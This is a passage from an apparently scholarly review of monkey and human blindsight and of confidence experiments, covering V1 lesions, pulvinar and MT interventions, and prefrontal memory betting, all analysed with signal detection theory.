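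With moving targets, G.Y.'s sensitivity matched in the two tasks. Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that he was only using different criteria, so the critics were right about those stimuli. A difference in sensitivity remained after the correction only with static targets, and the lights in the monkey experiments were mostly static.

### The same light in both tasks

Differences between tasks had weakened the earlier monkey work, and Yoshida and Isa designed their 2015 experiment to remove them. Their two macaques, T and A, had lost V1 on the left side. Both tasks used the same small spot as the target, at one of the same two positions, and the monkeys did both within a session. There was no white square to attract their gaze. Each block of trials used only one half of the visual field, so a light in the healthy half never competed with one in the affected half.

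In the yes-no task, where keeping the eyes still meant "no", 70% of trials were blank. When the targets were clear and in the healthy half, the two monkeys looked at them on 98.7% and 99.6% of target trials and kept their eyes still on 98.1% and 96.7% of blank trials, so they knew the rules.

Yoshida and Isa predicted how many targets a monkey should report in the yes-no task by doubling its forced-choice accuracy and subtracting one, which corrects for guessing. Monkey T was correct on 93.8% of forced-choice trials, so it should have reported 87.6% of the targets.

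| Target | Monkey | Forced choice correct | Hits expected | Hits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected half, contrast 0.7 | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected half, contrast 0.7 | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Healthy half, contrast 0.05 | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Healthy half, contrast 0.05 | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Both monkeys scored far below the prediction in the affected half. Monkey T's score comes from only 81 target trials, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, 61.7%, is well below the predicted 87.6%. Monkey A's interval is 52.2% to 65.4%.

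The lower rows of the table are a control for weak vision in general. Yoshida and Isa made the forced choice difficult in the healthy half of the visual field by showing very faint targets there, and the monkeys reported about as many targets as their forced-choice scores predicted. The control was needed because the target in the affected half was probably not far above threshold either. In *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, which covers the same two animals, monkey T needed a contrast of about 0.6 in the affected half to choose correctly among four positions on 62.5% of trials, compared with about 0.1 in the healthy half. These thresholds were measured seven months after surgery, at least nine months before the two tasks were compared.

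Slow decisions also seem unlikely to explain why a monkey sometimes failed to move its eyes. It had 700 milliseconds to respond, and only 1.3% of eye movements came after the first 350. If the monkey had often still been deciding when time ran out, many of its eye movements should have come just before the deadline.

The scores also help test whether lesioned monkeys merely follow a rule such as "respond to lights in the healthy half and otherwise report no light". T and A had learned both tasks before surgery, although their refresher training on the yes-no task afterwards used only the healthy half. A monkey following this rule would have ignored every target in the affected half, but T and A looked at more than half of those targets.

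### Why the percentages were not enough

The guessing correction does not account for the criterion, and a strict criterion could explain the shortfall by itself. In the simple model with equal spreads, monkey T's forced-choice score corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. An observer with that sensitivity would report 50.6% of targets if its criterion were strict enough to keep false alarms to about 1.5%. The corresponding false-alarm rate for monkey A is about 3.4%. Both rates are plausible, since the monkeys made false alarms on 1.9% and 3.3% of blanks when tested with clear targets in the healthy half.

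The results with faint targets don't show by themselves whether the monkeys lost sensitivity or only reported more cautiously. The same model also gives the healthy-half scores if the monkeys loosened their criterion and looked for a target on nearly a fifth of blanks. A critic could therefore explain the whole table by a strict criterion in one condition and a lax one in the other.

Yoshida and Isa answered this by varying the share of target trials between blocks. Each block had more than 100 trials, and they discarded the first 20 because the monkey was still adjusting. There were 6,043 trials from monkey T and 4,452 from monkey A.

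The ROC curve for the affected half was lopsided, so Yoshida and Isa measured sensitivity with Da, which allows for unequal spreads. They divided the forced-choice value by √2 and compared it with the yes-no value. In the affected half, yes-no sensitivity was clearly lower in both monkeys (Z = 13.2 for monkey T and 8.9 for monkey A, where a value around 2 usually counts as significant). With faint targets in the healthy half, the two values did not differ significantly in either monkey.

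Because Da does not depend on where the monkey sets its criterion, a strict criterion can't explain this result. The yes-no task is harder in one respect, because the monkey must watch two positions for a target that may not come, but it also had to watch two positions for the faint targets, and there the sensitivities agreed. The evidence is limited to two monkeys with one kind of lesion, though each completed thousands of trials and both showed the same pattern.

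### A bias towards "yes", and sensitivity above zero

In the affected half, the monkeys' criterion also leaned towards "yes", the opposite of cautious reporting. Yoshida and Isa estimated where each monkey set its criterion when half the trials contained a target. An ideal observer would then switch from "no" to "yes" at a log likelihood ratio of zero, where the evidence is equally likely to come from a target or a blank. With faint targets in the healthy half, the monkeys were close to this point (−0.35 for T and 0.01 for A, neither significantly different from zero). In the affected half both scored −0.80, so they moved their eyes even on evidence that favoured a blank. This bias was significant in monkey T and just short of significance in monkey A (p = 0.065).

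Unlike the monkeys, G.Y. was biased towards "no". Yoshida and Isa suggest that this is because he was describing his awareness, while the monkeys were working for juice. When experimenters told G.Y. to say "yes" if he saw the target and otherwise to guess whether there had been one, his bias disappeared. The monkeys may also have favoured "yes" because they had to suppress an eye movement to answer "no". In earlier work on eye movements, Yoshida's group had found that lesioned monkeys needed less evidence to look towards the affected half of the visual field than towards the healthy half.

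These two monkeys missed many targets even though they were biased towards reporting them. Lower sensitivity can produce that combination, but cautious reporting can't, at least when targets and blanks are equally common.

Both monkeys, T and A, still had yes-no sensitivity well above zero in the affected half, though they detected targets less well than their forced-choice scores predicted. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys had called nearly every target there a blank. Yoshida and Isa consider their milder result closer to the human evidence, because G.Y. also detected static targets better than chance.

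Yoshida and Isa offer two interpretations of the remaining sensitivity. The monkeys may have guessed that a target was present without any awareness of it, or they may have had the bare feeling that something was happening, which some patients report without seeing a shape or a colour. Yoshida and Isa lean towards the first interpretation because the monkeys' targets were static. In G.Y., the two sensitivities differed only for static targets, and patients mostly report the feeling with moving ones. This is a long chain of inference that relies heavily on one patient. The monkeys' data directly show only a loss of sensitivity in one task relative to the other.

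### Is human blindsight just weak sight?

How to interpret the monkeys' results depends on the human case, which is also in dispute. The 2022 review *The nature of blindsight* presents the usual view, that the gap between forced-choice and yes-no sensitivity is a sign that patients have some unconscious information they can use for choosing but not for detecting. Phillips argues instead that patients have conscious vision in the blind field, though it is severely degraded and different in kind from ordinary sight. On his account, they don't acknowledge it because their criterion for saying that they see is very strict.

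Phillips's best evidence is that patients' reports change with the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white patch at many places in G.Y.'s blind field. When they asked him to press a key whenever he saw something, he hardly responded outside the small area that his remaining cortex serves. When they asked him to press it whenever he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the field. The patches were the same, so Phillips concludes that the wording changed G.Y.'s criterion.

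The answers a patient can choose from also affect what she reports. Patient S.L. first classified each trial as "seen" or "guessed", and later used a four-point scale. Some of what she had called guesses turned out to be "weak experience" on the longer scale. When she chose "no experience", her answers were no better than chance. If unconscious vision had been guiding her, she should still have done better than chance on those trials.

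Phillips also suggests that patients with such vision notice that one region stands out from its surroundings, without seeing a colour or an object there. One patient could locate a shape only if it had a sharp border. G.Y. could tell a red patch from a blue one 92% of the time when it appeared suddenly, but only 48% of the time, which is chance, when it was already there as he opened his eyes. He once compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background. A person with only this kind of experience might well hesitate to call it seeing.

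Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something but deny that this explains their performance, because a patient who experiences only "something there" can't use that experience to tell which of two shapes is present. They suspect that patients learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and call that awareness. They also note that S.L. performed at chance in four of the five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her reports didn't reliably indicate what she could do.

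Their main evidence is an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed G.Y. weaker stimuli in the healthy half of his visual field until he was equally accurate in both halves. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the healthy half and 3% in the blind half. In his article, Phillips answers arguments of this kind by saying that equal scores don't imply equal vision, because a colour-blind driver can identify a red traffic light by its position as accurately as another driver does by its colour. If the two halves of G.Y.'s visual field look different to him, he may apply different criteria for reporting awareness in each.

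G.Y. also bet on his answers in this experiment. He bet about as often in the blind half as in the healthy half, but his bets in the blind half distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Phillips objects that the measure was open to bias and that the payoffs rewarded betting on every answer, whatever one knew. Michel and Lau reply to the first objection that G.Y. was equally willing to bet on both sides. The second is a fair criticism of the design, but if G.Y. had simply bet on everything, his bets could not have tracked his accuracy better on one side than on the other. Because accuracy and the number of bets were both matched, the difference is reasonable evidence of reduced metacognitive sensitivity in the blind half, meaning that he was worse at telling which answers to trust, not less confident in general. This finding is separate from the 3% of trials on which he reported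 awareness.

### A criterion that wobbles

The gap in sensitivity for static targets, which Yoshida and Isa also found in monkeys, is the hardest result for Phillips to explain. An unstable criterion can lower measured d′, although a strict one does not. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 has a criterion that varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. This variation has the same effect as adding noise to the evidence, so the observer's measured yes-no d′ falls to about 1.4. Forced-choice accuracy stays at 92% because that task needs no criterion for "yes".

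Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001, after finding that G.Y.'s answers depended on his earlier ones in a way consistent with a drifting criterion. Phillips adopts it because it requires only one conscious signal to explain both tasks. He also questions the √2 rule, which some experiments with healthy observers have failed to confirm.

Michel and Lau ask what causes the drift, which they do not dispute. G.Y.'s criterion was stable for moving targets, of which he was sometimes aware, and unstable for static ones. They suggest that people normally keep their criterion steady by answering "yes" when they see something, and that a patient who sees nothing cannot do this and has to work out a rule. On this account, the lack of awareness causes the drift. Phillips attributes it instead to a lack of past experience to compare the stimulus with. Michel and Lau reply that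 he would then have to explain why G.Y. had enough such experience with movement.

This dispute rests on a more basic disagreement about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for responding that doesn't affect the experience itself. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which a person has no experience of the stimulus. They cite a study in which researchers altered the activity of V1 neurons in mice during presentations the mice couldn't predict. The mice became more or less willing to respond, with little change in sensitivity, and the shifts came too quickly to be a change of strategy. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, had already warned that trying to eliminate every criterion effect may mislead researchers. Phillips replies that a single criterion is the simpler theory, and that changes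 in wording or motivation, which shift patients' reports, are most naturally explained as acting on the response.

### A criterion that fails to adjust

In 2012 Ko and Lau proposed that damage to V1 disturbs the criterion because the signal shrinks after the lesion while the observer keeps using a criterion suited to the old one. Consider the observer whose evidence averages 0 on blanks and 2 on targets, with a standard deviation of 1 and a criterion of 1. If the lesion halves all the evidence from the affected side, the target average falls to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The d′ is still 2, because the distance between the averages and the spread have shrunk by the same factor. But if the criterion stays at 1, the observer now reports 50% of targets and about 2% of blanks.

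These rates match those of the cautious observer at the start of this section, although this observer has not become cautious. We therefore can't distinguish the two observers by their hit and false-alarm rates. Michel and Lau add that if a perceptual criterion also failed to adjust, the stimulus would disappear from experience as well as from the reports.

Ko and Lau regard the failure as one of metacognition, since the observer no longer has an accurate picture of its own signals. *Deflating inflation*, a critique of this line of work, argues that Ko and Lau assume without argument that a patient's criterion and confidence ratings reveal what the patient experiences. This is a good objection because the model can explain why a patient says "no" whether the patient saw dimly or saw nothing.

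### What the dispute means for the monkeys

Phillips restricts his argument to people, but it extends easily to monkeys. If he is right, monkeys without V1 have poor conscious vision and sometimes fail to report it. That could still be true of Cowey and Stoerig's animals, whose sensitivity in the yes-no task nobody could estimate. It is harder to maintain for monkeys T and A, because their criterion leaned towards "yes". On his account, only a drifting criterion could then explain their lower yes-no sensitivity. Yoshida and Isa's analysis does not exclude drift within a block, but the drift would have to be much stronger with targets in the affected half than with faint targets in the healthy half. Trial-by-trial records could test this, because a drifting criterion should leave runs of "yes" and "no" answers that the targets don't explain, as it seems to have done in G.Y.

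Ko and Lau's proposal also fits the same two monkeys poorly. A criterion left over from before the lesion should have biased them towards "no", but they showed the opposite bias. They also adjusted their criterion as the share of target trials changed. They had more than a year of recovery and thousands of rewarded trials in which to learn a new criterion. Patients may not get that opportunity in daily life, where nobody tells them what they have missed. The proposal may fit monkeys better soon after surgery than after long practice.

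Michel and Lau treat the monkey result as support for their view that V1 damage impairs detection itself. The ROC data do support that view, but they don't show that the monkeys were unaware of the targets they located. The monkeys' other abilities are consistent with either interpretation. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* reports that monkeys T and A could remember the position of a target in the affected half of the visual field for up to two seconds, and that they reacted faster when an arrow at the centre of the screen had pointed to the correct side. The paper describes these targets as "invisible" and concludes that attention and awareness can be separated. Phillips argues that patients' ability to use such information in deliberate choices is a reason to think the information is conscious.

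None of these experiments asked a monkey to judge its own accuracy. Yoshida and Isa speculate that their animals had little confidence in what they saw in the affected half of the visual field, and say that testing this would require a confidence judgement in addition to the "yes" or "no". Other laboratories could prepare monkeys for such a test using the lesion protocol that Takakuwa and colleagues published at the end of 2022. Having lesioned monkeys bet on their answers would show whether they can tell their correct choices from their guesses, which can't be determined from their failure to report a light.

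## 2013 to 2024: silencing the pulvinar makes monkeys decline tests they could pass

Researchers had already studied confidence reports while silencing a visual structure other than V1. Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, recorded from the pulvinar of macaques and then inactivated it. The pulvinar is a visual part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain best known for relaying signals from the senses to the cortex. Much of the pulvinar's input comes from the cortex, and its output goes back there. Its lower part connects mainly with visual areas, and its upper, or dorsal, part with the parietal and prefrontal cortex, among others.

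### Neurons that fire less when the answer is doubtful

The monkeys watched a patch of coloured dots, some moving up and some moving down, and sorted it into one of two categories by choosing one of two bars by hand. Komura and colleagues could make the category obvious or almost impossible to tell by changing the mixture of dots. In a second version of the task, the monkeys could also choose a third "escape" bar in the centre, which always gave a small reward, and this choice served as a report of low confidence.

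Komura and colleagues recorded from 535 neurons in the pulvinar, and 163 of them (30%) fired less as the patch became more ambiguous. They also recorded from 83 neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to V1, and found none that did this. If the pulvinar neurons had fired less only because an ambiguous patch is a weaker visual stimulus, LGN neurons should have fired less too.

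Most pulvinar responses did not indicate which category the monkey had perceived. They were weaker on trials where the monkey declined the test, and *Cerebral hierarchies*, a later paper on the pulvinar, notes that this difference remained even between trials with equally clear stimuli. The responses therefore varied with the monkey's internal state as well as with the stimulus.

Komura and colleagues explained these responses with a model in which confidence is the distance of the evidence from the boundary between the categories. This is the signal detection account described earlier, and it predicts that clearer patches raise confidence in correct answers but lower it in errors. Suppose that positive evidence favours the correct category, the boundary is at 0, and the evidence varies with a standard deviation of 1. With an ambiguous patch, for which the evidence averages 0.5, the average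 distance from the boundary is 1.0 for correct answers and 0.64 for errors. With a clear patch, for which the evidence averages 2, the distance grows to 2.1 for correct answers but shrinks to 0.37 for errors, because noise seldom pushes the evidence far past the boundary.

Distance has no sign, so it is the same for evidence of 1.5 in favour of either category. This would explain why a neuron could follow the monkey's confidence without distinguishing the categories. Escape trials have the shortest distances, so the model also accounts for the low firing on those trials.

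Other signals could produce a similar pattern. *Cerebral hierarchies* interprets the neurons as encoding precision, or how reliable the sensory evidence is, which the brain could use to decide how much weight to give that evidence. A neuron that signalled the expected amount of juice might also fire less for ambiguous patches, since the monkey gets less juice from them on average. Recordings can show that a signal varies with confidence, but testing whether the monkey's choices depend on that signal requires an intervention.

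### What the injections changed

Komura and colleagues injected muscimol at 22 sites in the pulvinar of two monkeys. The monkeys categorised the patches as accurately as before. They chose the escape bar more often, but only when the patch was in the half of the visual field opposite the injection. Silencing the LGN impaired both categorisation and performance in the opt-out task.

In the recordings from untreated animals, low pulvinar firing had preceded escapes. Muscimol lowers firing, so the increase in escapes after the injections is in the expected direction.

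The effect occurred on only one side, which rules out several simpler explanations. A monkey that was tired, drowsy or less thirsty after the injection should have escaped more often wherever the patch appeared. Patches on the unaffected side therefore served as a control within the same session.

Slightly weaker vision is also a poor explanation for the extra escapes. Suppose the evidence for a patch averages 1, again with a standard deviation of 1, and a monkey escapes whenever the evidence is within 0.5 of the boundary. It would escape on 24% of trials, and without the escape bar it would be correct on 84%. If the average fell to 0.9, escapes would rise to 26% and accuracy without the escape bar would fall to 82%. In this model, weaker vision could not cause a large rise in escapes without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The LGN injections confirm that the categorisation task could reveal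 a loss of vision.

The monkeys were judging a patch of dots, so this is a dissociation in perception. It is not evidence about bets on memory, which other researchers tested in prefrontal experiments from 2017. Unlike the monkeys with V1 lesions, these monkeys could decline a judgement they were still able to make.

### Fewer commitments or worse self-knowledge?

More frequent escapes mean a lower confidence level, but they don't show whether the monkey had become worse at telling which of its answers would be right. The rows below illustrate the difference with the same hypothetical monkey, which in every row would be right on 84% of trials if it had to answer them all.

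| | Escapes | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injection | 24% | 91% |
| Escapes whenever the evidence is within 1 of the boundary | 48% | 96% |
| Same rule as before, plus extra escapes at random | 48% | 91% |
| All escapes at random | 48% | 84% |

In the second row, the monkey has become more cautious but still declines the trials with the weakest evidence, so its remaining answers are more accurate. In the last row, its escapes are unrelated to the evidence, so being able to decline no longer improves its accuracy. The row above that shows a partial loss, in which only some escapes follow the evidence. An experimenter who looked only at the escape rate and at accuracy in the task without the escape bar could not tell these outcomes apart.

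Even the monkey in the second row would have been right on 81% of the additional trials it now declines. A high success rate on declined trials therefore doesn't prove that self-monitoring has failed, because the animal may only be demanding more evidence before it commits.

Under the distance model, the second row is a natural reading of the pulvinar result. Suppose the injection halves the distance signal that guides the escape decision but leaves the evidence used for categorisation unchanged. A monkey that still escapes whenever this signal is below 0.5 will now escape whenever the true distance is below 1. Its confidence level falls, but it still escapes on the trials with the weakest evidence. This resembles Ko and Lau's proposal about V1 damage, in which a signal shrinks and the observer keeps using the old criterion. But if the injection abolished the signal or added noise to it,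 metacognitive sensitivity would fall too.

The increase in escapes and the unchanged categorisation are compatible with all these possibilities, so they do not establish a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. The direct test would compare accuracy on trials the monkey chose to answer with accuracy on trials it could not decline, using the same patches, before and after the injection. Experiments that steer a language model towards abstention need the same comparison, because a model may also decline more questions without getting worse at picking out those it would get wrong.

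### A bias against one side of space

The effect was limited to one side, which suggests another explanation that doesn't involve confidence. People with pulvinar damage often develop spatial neglect, ignoring one side of space. *Pulvinar inactivation disrupts selection of movement plans* (2010), an earlier study by Melanie Wilke and colleagues, reports a similar syndrome in macaques after an injection into the dorsal pulvinar on one side. The monkeys selected fewer targets on the side opposite the injection, with both their hands and their eyes, and explored that side less. Neither a blind region nor a basic problem with movement explained these deficits.

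Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2013), in *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making*, then measured the bias in two monkeys. One or two coloured squares flashed briefly, and five seconds later the monkey had to look from memory to where a square had been. When two squares offered the same reward, the monkey could choose either. After the injection, choices of the side opposite the injection fell from 78% to 42% in one monkey and from 31% to 5% in the other. When only one square had appeared, both monkeys usually still looked to the correct place, although they were slower to start looking towards the side opposite the injection.

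A larger reward mostly overcame the bias. When choosing the square on the opposite side earned three times as much water, the two monkeys chose it on 79% and 96% of trials, compared with 96% and 100% without an injection. Making the square more visible helped less. In the one monkey tested, brightening the square on the opposite side and dimming the other raised choices of the brighter square from 22% to only 40%. Wilke and colleagues therefore argue that the injection made the monkeys less willing to move towards that side, rather than making the targets there much harder to see. They could not rule out that the monkeys occasionally failed to notice one of the squares.

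Kaduk, Wilke and Kagan (2024), in *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, added a difficult perceptual judgement, which neither of these earlier studies had required. Two monkeys had to look at a red dot if one appeared and keep their eyes on the centre if they saw only distractors, which were either yellow (easy to tell from red) or orange (hard). A dot could appear alone or with a second dot on the opposite side. Each monkey completed seven sessions with an injection and seven control sessions, and made more than 10,000 choices after the injection or control procedure.

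Under signal detection theory, a bias and a loss of vision should have different effects. A monkey that avoids the side opposite the silenced pulvinar should look less often at both red and orange dots there, so hits and false alarms should both fall. A monkey that has trouble telling red from orange should make fewer hits but more false alarms.

Kaduk and colleagues found mainly the first pattern. With two red dots or two distractors on the screen, both monkeys' criteria shifted away from the opposite side, and with the difficult orange distractors their d′ on that side did not change significantly. In some other conditions d′ did fall. Kaduk and colleagues attribute most of these decreases to a floor effect, because the monkeys already made almost no false alarms and avoiding one side could lower only their hits, which reduces the calculated d′. One monkey also lost sensitivity on both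 sides when a red dot appeared with an orange one. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that it had been comparing the two dots directly and could no longer do this well. This explanation is plausible but was proposed after the fact, so there may still be a small perceptual impairment when two stimuli compete.

An older experiment is also a reason to limit the claim that perception is unaffected. According to *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, Robert Desimone and colleagues found in 1990 that inactivating part of the lateral pulvinar lowered accuracy only a little when a monkey judged a single coloured stimulus. Accuracy fell significantly when the target was on the side opposite the inactivated pulvinar and a distractor was on the other side. Komura and colleagues used no distractor, so their categorisation result may hold only when nothing else draws the monkey's attention.

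### Could the bias explain the escapes?

A simple bias in reaching cannot explain the increase in escapes. The monkeys answered by reaching to places unrelated to the patch's position. If an injection had made them reluctant to reach to one side, it should have affected their responses to patches in both halves of the visual field. Instead, the increase depended on where the patch appeared.

A bias against stimuli on one side, whichever movement the monkey has to make, fits the results much better. On this account, a patch on the affected side has less influence on the monkey's choice of action, but still enough for the monkey to choose the right category when it has to answer. When it can instead choose a central bar for a guaranteed reward, it does so more often. This explains the unchanged categorisation, the increase in escapes and the restriction to one side without assuming that the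 monkey became less sure of the category.

The 2024 experiment supports one important part of this explanation, that the bias can favour the centre even without a rival stimulus on the healthy side. When a single dot appeared, the monkeys could look at it or keep looking at the centre, much as the alternative to categorising the patch was to choose a central bar. After the injection, both monkeys tended to look less often at single dots on the side opposite the injection, but the shift was significant in only one of them. The monkeys also responded by looking directly at the dot, so the data can't separate a bias in eye movements from a bias in choosing stimuli by position, as Kaduk and colleagues acknowledge. Only a bias in choosing by position would carry over to a task answered with bars.

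Kaduk and colleagues had no confidence task. They consider it possible that lower confidence about the affected side made the monkeys choose stimuli there less often, or that a general bias against that side lowered their confidence. The monkeys' free choices in Wilke's study are harder to explain by confidence alone, because the monkeys could still locate single targets on the affected side well but chose that side much less often than before when the rewards were equal. But a spatial bias alone does not explain why pulvinar neurons in untreated monkeys fire less as a patch becomes more ambiguous.

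*Engagement of Pulvino-cortical Feedforward and Feedback Pathways in Cognitive Computations* (Jaramillo, Mejias and Wang, 2019) presents a computer model in which one circuit produces both effects. Two groups of simulated cortical neurons, one for each answer, compete until one is much more active than the other. Each group excites the model pulvinar directly and inhibits it through a neighbouring part of the thalamus. When a group fires rapidly, its excitatory connection strengthens and its inhibitory one weakens; when it fires slowly, inhibition dominates. The combined input from both groups is roughly the absolute difference between their firing rates, a neural version of distance from the boundary. The pulvinar sends this signal back to the cortex and helps the more active group win.

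In the model, the monkey escapes if the two groups' firing rates differ by less than four spikes per second when it has to decide. Removing the pulvinar's feedback leaves the rates closer together, so escapes become more common. When the groups represent targets on the left and right and the simulated damage affects only one side, the model chooses that side less often, and a larger reward reduces the bias, as in Wilke's monkeys. Jaramillo and colleagues designed the circuit with these experiments in mind, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that the brain works this way. The model does show that a spatial bias and a rise in escapes could have a common cause.

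To decide between the explanations, an experimenter would need to make the monkey uncertain about its reward but not about what it sees. Suppose all the dots in a patch move in one direction, so the category is obvious, but a cue indicates that a correct answer will be rewarded on only 70% of trials. With a suitable reward for escaping, an untreated monkey would sometimes answer and sometimes escape. If the pulvinar injection causes a general bias against the affected side, the monkey should escape more often from these patches too. If the injection only makes the monkey less confident about what it sees, its choices on these patches should barely change, but it should still escape more often from ambiguous ones.

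Simply increasing the reward for correct answers would be less informative. It should reduce escapes under either explanation, because a larger reward makes answering worthwhile at a lower chance of success. Moving the escape bar would test for a reaching bias, but not for a bias against stimuli on one side.

### Areas where choice and confidence move together

Interventions in the motion areas of the visual cortex have had a different effect. In the middle temporal area (MT), neighbouring neurons respond most to the same direction of movement, so a weak electric current can add evidence for one direction. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues applied such a current at 63 sites in MT and the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST) in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014). Their two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and, on a random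 half of trials, could take a sure bet instead.

The current affected the monkeys' choices as if the dots had moved more strongly in the neurons' preferred direction. The monkeys chose that direction more often. They also took the sure bet less often when the dots moved that way and more often when the dots moved the opposite way. Across sites, the shift in direction choices correlated at 0.87 with the shift in sure bets. The monkeys did not become generally more cautious on stimulated trials.

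The monkeys also remained more accurate when they turned down the sure bet than when it wasn't offered, so their confidence reports still carried information about their accuracy even though the current had altered the evidence. They could also report a drop in confidence when the evidence became worse. In a control with about ten times as much current, which activated neurons with many different preferences, they were less accurate and chose the sure bet on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

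Stimulation might affect an area differently from silencing it. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used a virus to give MT neurons a light-sensitive protein, then briefly suppressed small groups of them with a red laser while two monkeys did the same task. Where the laser suppressed activity by more than 45%, direction choices and sure bets again shifted together. Choices shifted against the neurons' preferred direction as if the share of dots moving together had changed by 2.1 percentage points, and sure bets shifted by the equivalent of 2.9 points.

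In the model that Fetsch and colleagues fitted to the stimulation data, the monkey adds up motion evidence over time, chooses a direction from the sign of the total, and takes the sure bet if the odds of being right are too low. They could explain the effect of the current by changing the evidence and keeping the betting rule the same. The LGN result is consistent with this model, since damage early in the visual pathway should weaken the evidence for both responses. The pulvinar injections changed only the escapes, which suggests that they affected how the monkey used the evidence to decide whether to commit, or the value of the available actions, much more than the evidence for the category.

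In the MT experiments, the sure bet appeared unpredictably after the dots had gone, so the monkeys had good reason to decide on a direction every time. Repeating the pulvinar injections with this design would let researchers compare accuracy on the same dots with and without the sure bet on offer. That would help show whether the extra escapes still fell mainly on trials the monkey would have got wrong.

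The laser study complicates the finding that silencing the pulvinar left categorisation unchanged. In longer sessions, the laser shifted direction choices by 3.5% during the first 500 trials but by only 0.7% afterwards, and the shift in sure bets fell from 3.8% to almost nothing, even though the laser kept suppressing the neurons. The effect on sure bets seemed to fade sooner than the effect on choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The laser also affected behaviour mostly on trials where the dots appeared for less than about 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that other parts of the brain quickly stopped relying on the suppressed neurons and used different sources of evidence.

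Muscimol acts for hours, which gives the rest of the brain ample time to compensate. The monkeys' unchanged accuracy therefore shows that they could categorise the patches without normal activity at the injected sites, but the pulvinar may still contribute to categorisation in an untreated animal. Suppressing the pulvinar with light on randomly chosen trials, and showing the patches only briefly, would leave less time for this compensation.

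## 2017 and 2018: silencing prefrontal areas impairs bets on memory and spares memory

The pulvinar experiment did not show whether the extra escapes still fell on trials the monkey would have got wrong. A task in which the monkey bets after every answer avoids this problem. In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto, Yasushi Miyashita and their colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Juntendo University used such a task and injected muscimol into the prefrontal cortex. Their monkeys bet on what they remembered, not on what they were looking at. After the injections, the monkeys recognised pictures about as well as before, but their bets on some of those pictures matched their accuracy less closely.

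### Four pictures, an answer and a bet

Miyamoto and colleagues trained two female Japanese macaques, E and O. A monkey pulled a joystick to start a trial and saw four pictures of objects, one after another, for 0.7 seconds each. After a delay of 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, a test picture appeared beside a symbol that meant "not seen" (a triangle for E, a cross for O). The test picture was one of the four on half the trials. The monkey had to push the joystick towards the picture if it had been shown earlier in the trial, and towards the symbol if it had not.

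The monkey got no juice at this point and no sign of whether it was right. After a pause of at least four seconds, a pink and a green target appeared, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Like the picture and the symbol, the targets swapped sides at random, so the monkey could not plan the movement for its bet while it was answering.

Monkey O started untrained and took four months to learn the recognition test. Both monkeys then took five months to learn to bet. They passed when phi, the correlation between being right and betting high, was above zero three days in a row, both for pictures from the list and for new ones.

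A "new" picture was one that the monkey had not yet seen that day. The monkey had usually seen it on earlier days, because the experimenters used the same 1,000 pictures every day and showed each one in only one trial per day.

### When a high bet pays

The two monkeys worked for different amounts of juice.

| | Monkey E | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, high bet | 0.8 mL | 1.1 mL |
| Wrong answer, high bet | nothing, and a 10-second time-out | nothing, and a 10-second time-out |
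| Right answer, low bet | 0.6 mL | 0.6 mL |
| Wrong answer, low bet | 0.5 mL | 0.4 mL |

Let p be the chance that the monkey's answer is right. For monkey E, a high bet brings 0.8p millilitres on average, and a low bet brings 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p. The two are equal when 0.7p = 0.5, so a high bet brings more on average when E is more than about 71% likely to be right. For monkey O, a high bet brings 1.1p and a low bet brings 0.4 + 0.2p, so the break-even chance is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%.

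Monkey O's figure is odd because a blind guess between the picture and the symbol is right half the time. If only juice mattered, O should have bet high on every trial, even when it had no idea, and its only reason to bet low was the time-out.

The time-out raises the break-even chance for both monkeys. If waiting ten seconds is as bad as losing c millilitres of juice, the break-even chances become (0.5 + c) ÷ (0.7 + c) for E and (0.4 + c) ÷ (0.9 + c) for O. A trial takes roughly 20 seconds and earns about 0.6 mL, so a monkey could earn about 0.3 mL in ten seconds. Using that for c would put the break-even chances at 80% for E and 58% for O. These numbers are rough, since a monkey may mind waiting more or less than this and may dislike risk.

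During training, Miyamoto and colleagues adjusted the rewards until each monkey chose high and low bets about equally often, and then kept them fixed. A high bet from O may therefore reflect less certainty than a high bet from E. This difference matters little for phi, and the even split avoids the low phi scores that result when a monkey rarely bets high. Because a low bet brought slightly more reward after a right answer than after a wrong one, a monkey had some reason to try hard on the memory test even if it was going to bet low.

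### What the monkeys' bets followed

Before any injections, each monkey completed 16 sessions outside the scanner, 32 in total. Both monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Phi and meta-d′ were clearly above zero, and the two measures correlated at 0.84 across sessions.

The monkeys recognised the first and last pictures in a list better than the middle two, and they responded fastest to the last one. Miyamoto and colleagues took the faster responses as a sign that recognising the last picture depends on a different memory process. They therefore analysed bets on the last picture, which they call "recent", separately from bets on the three earlier ones, which they call "remote". Even the first picture had appeared less than ten seconds before the test, although Juntendo University's press release, *回顧と自己省察を実現する大脳メカニズムを発見！* (2017), describes the earlier pictures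 as long-term memories.

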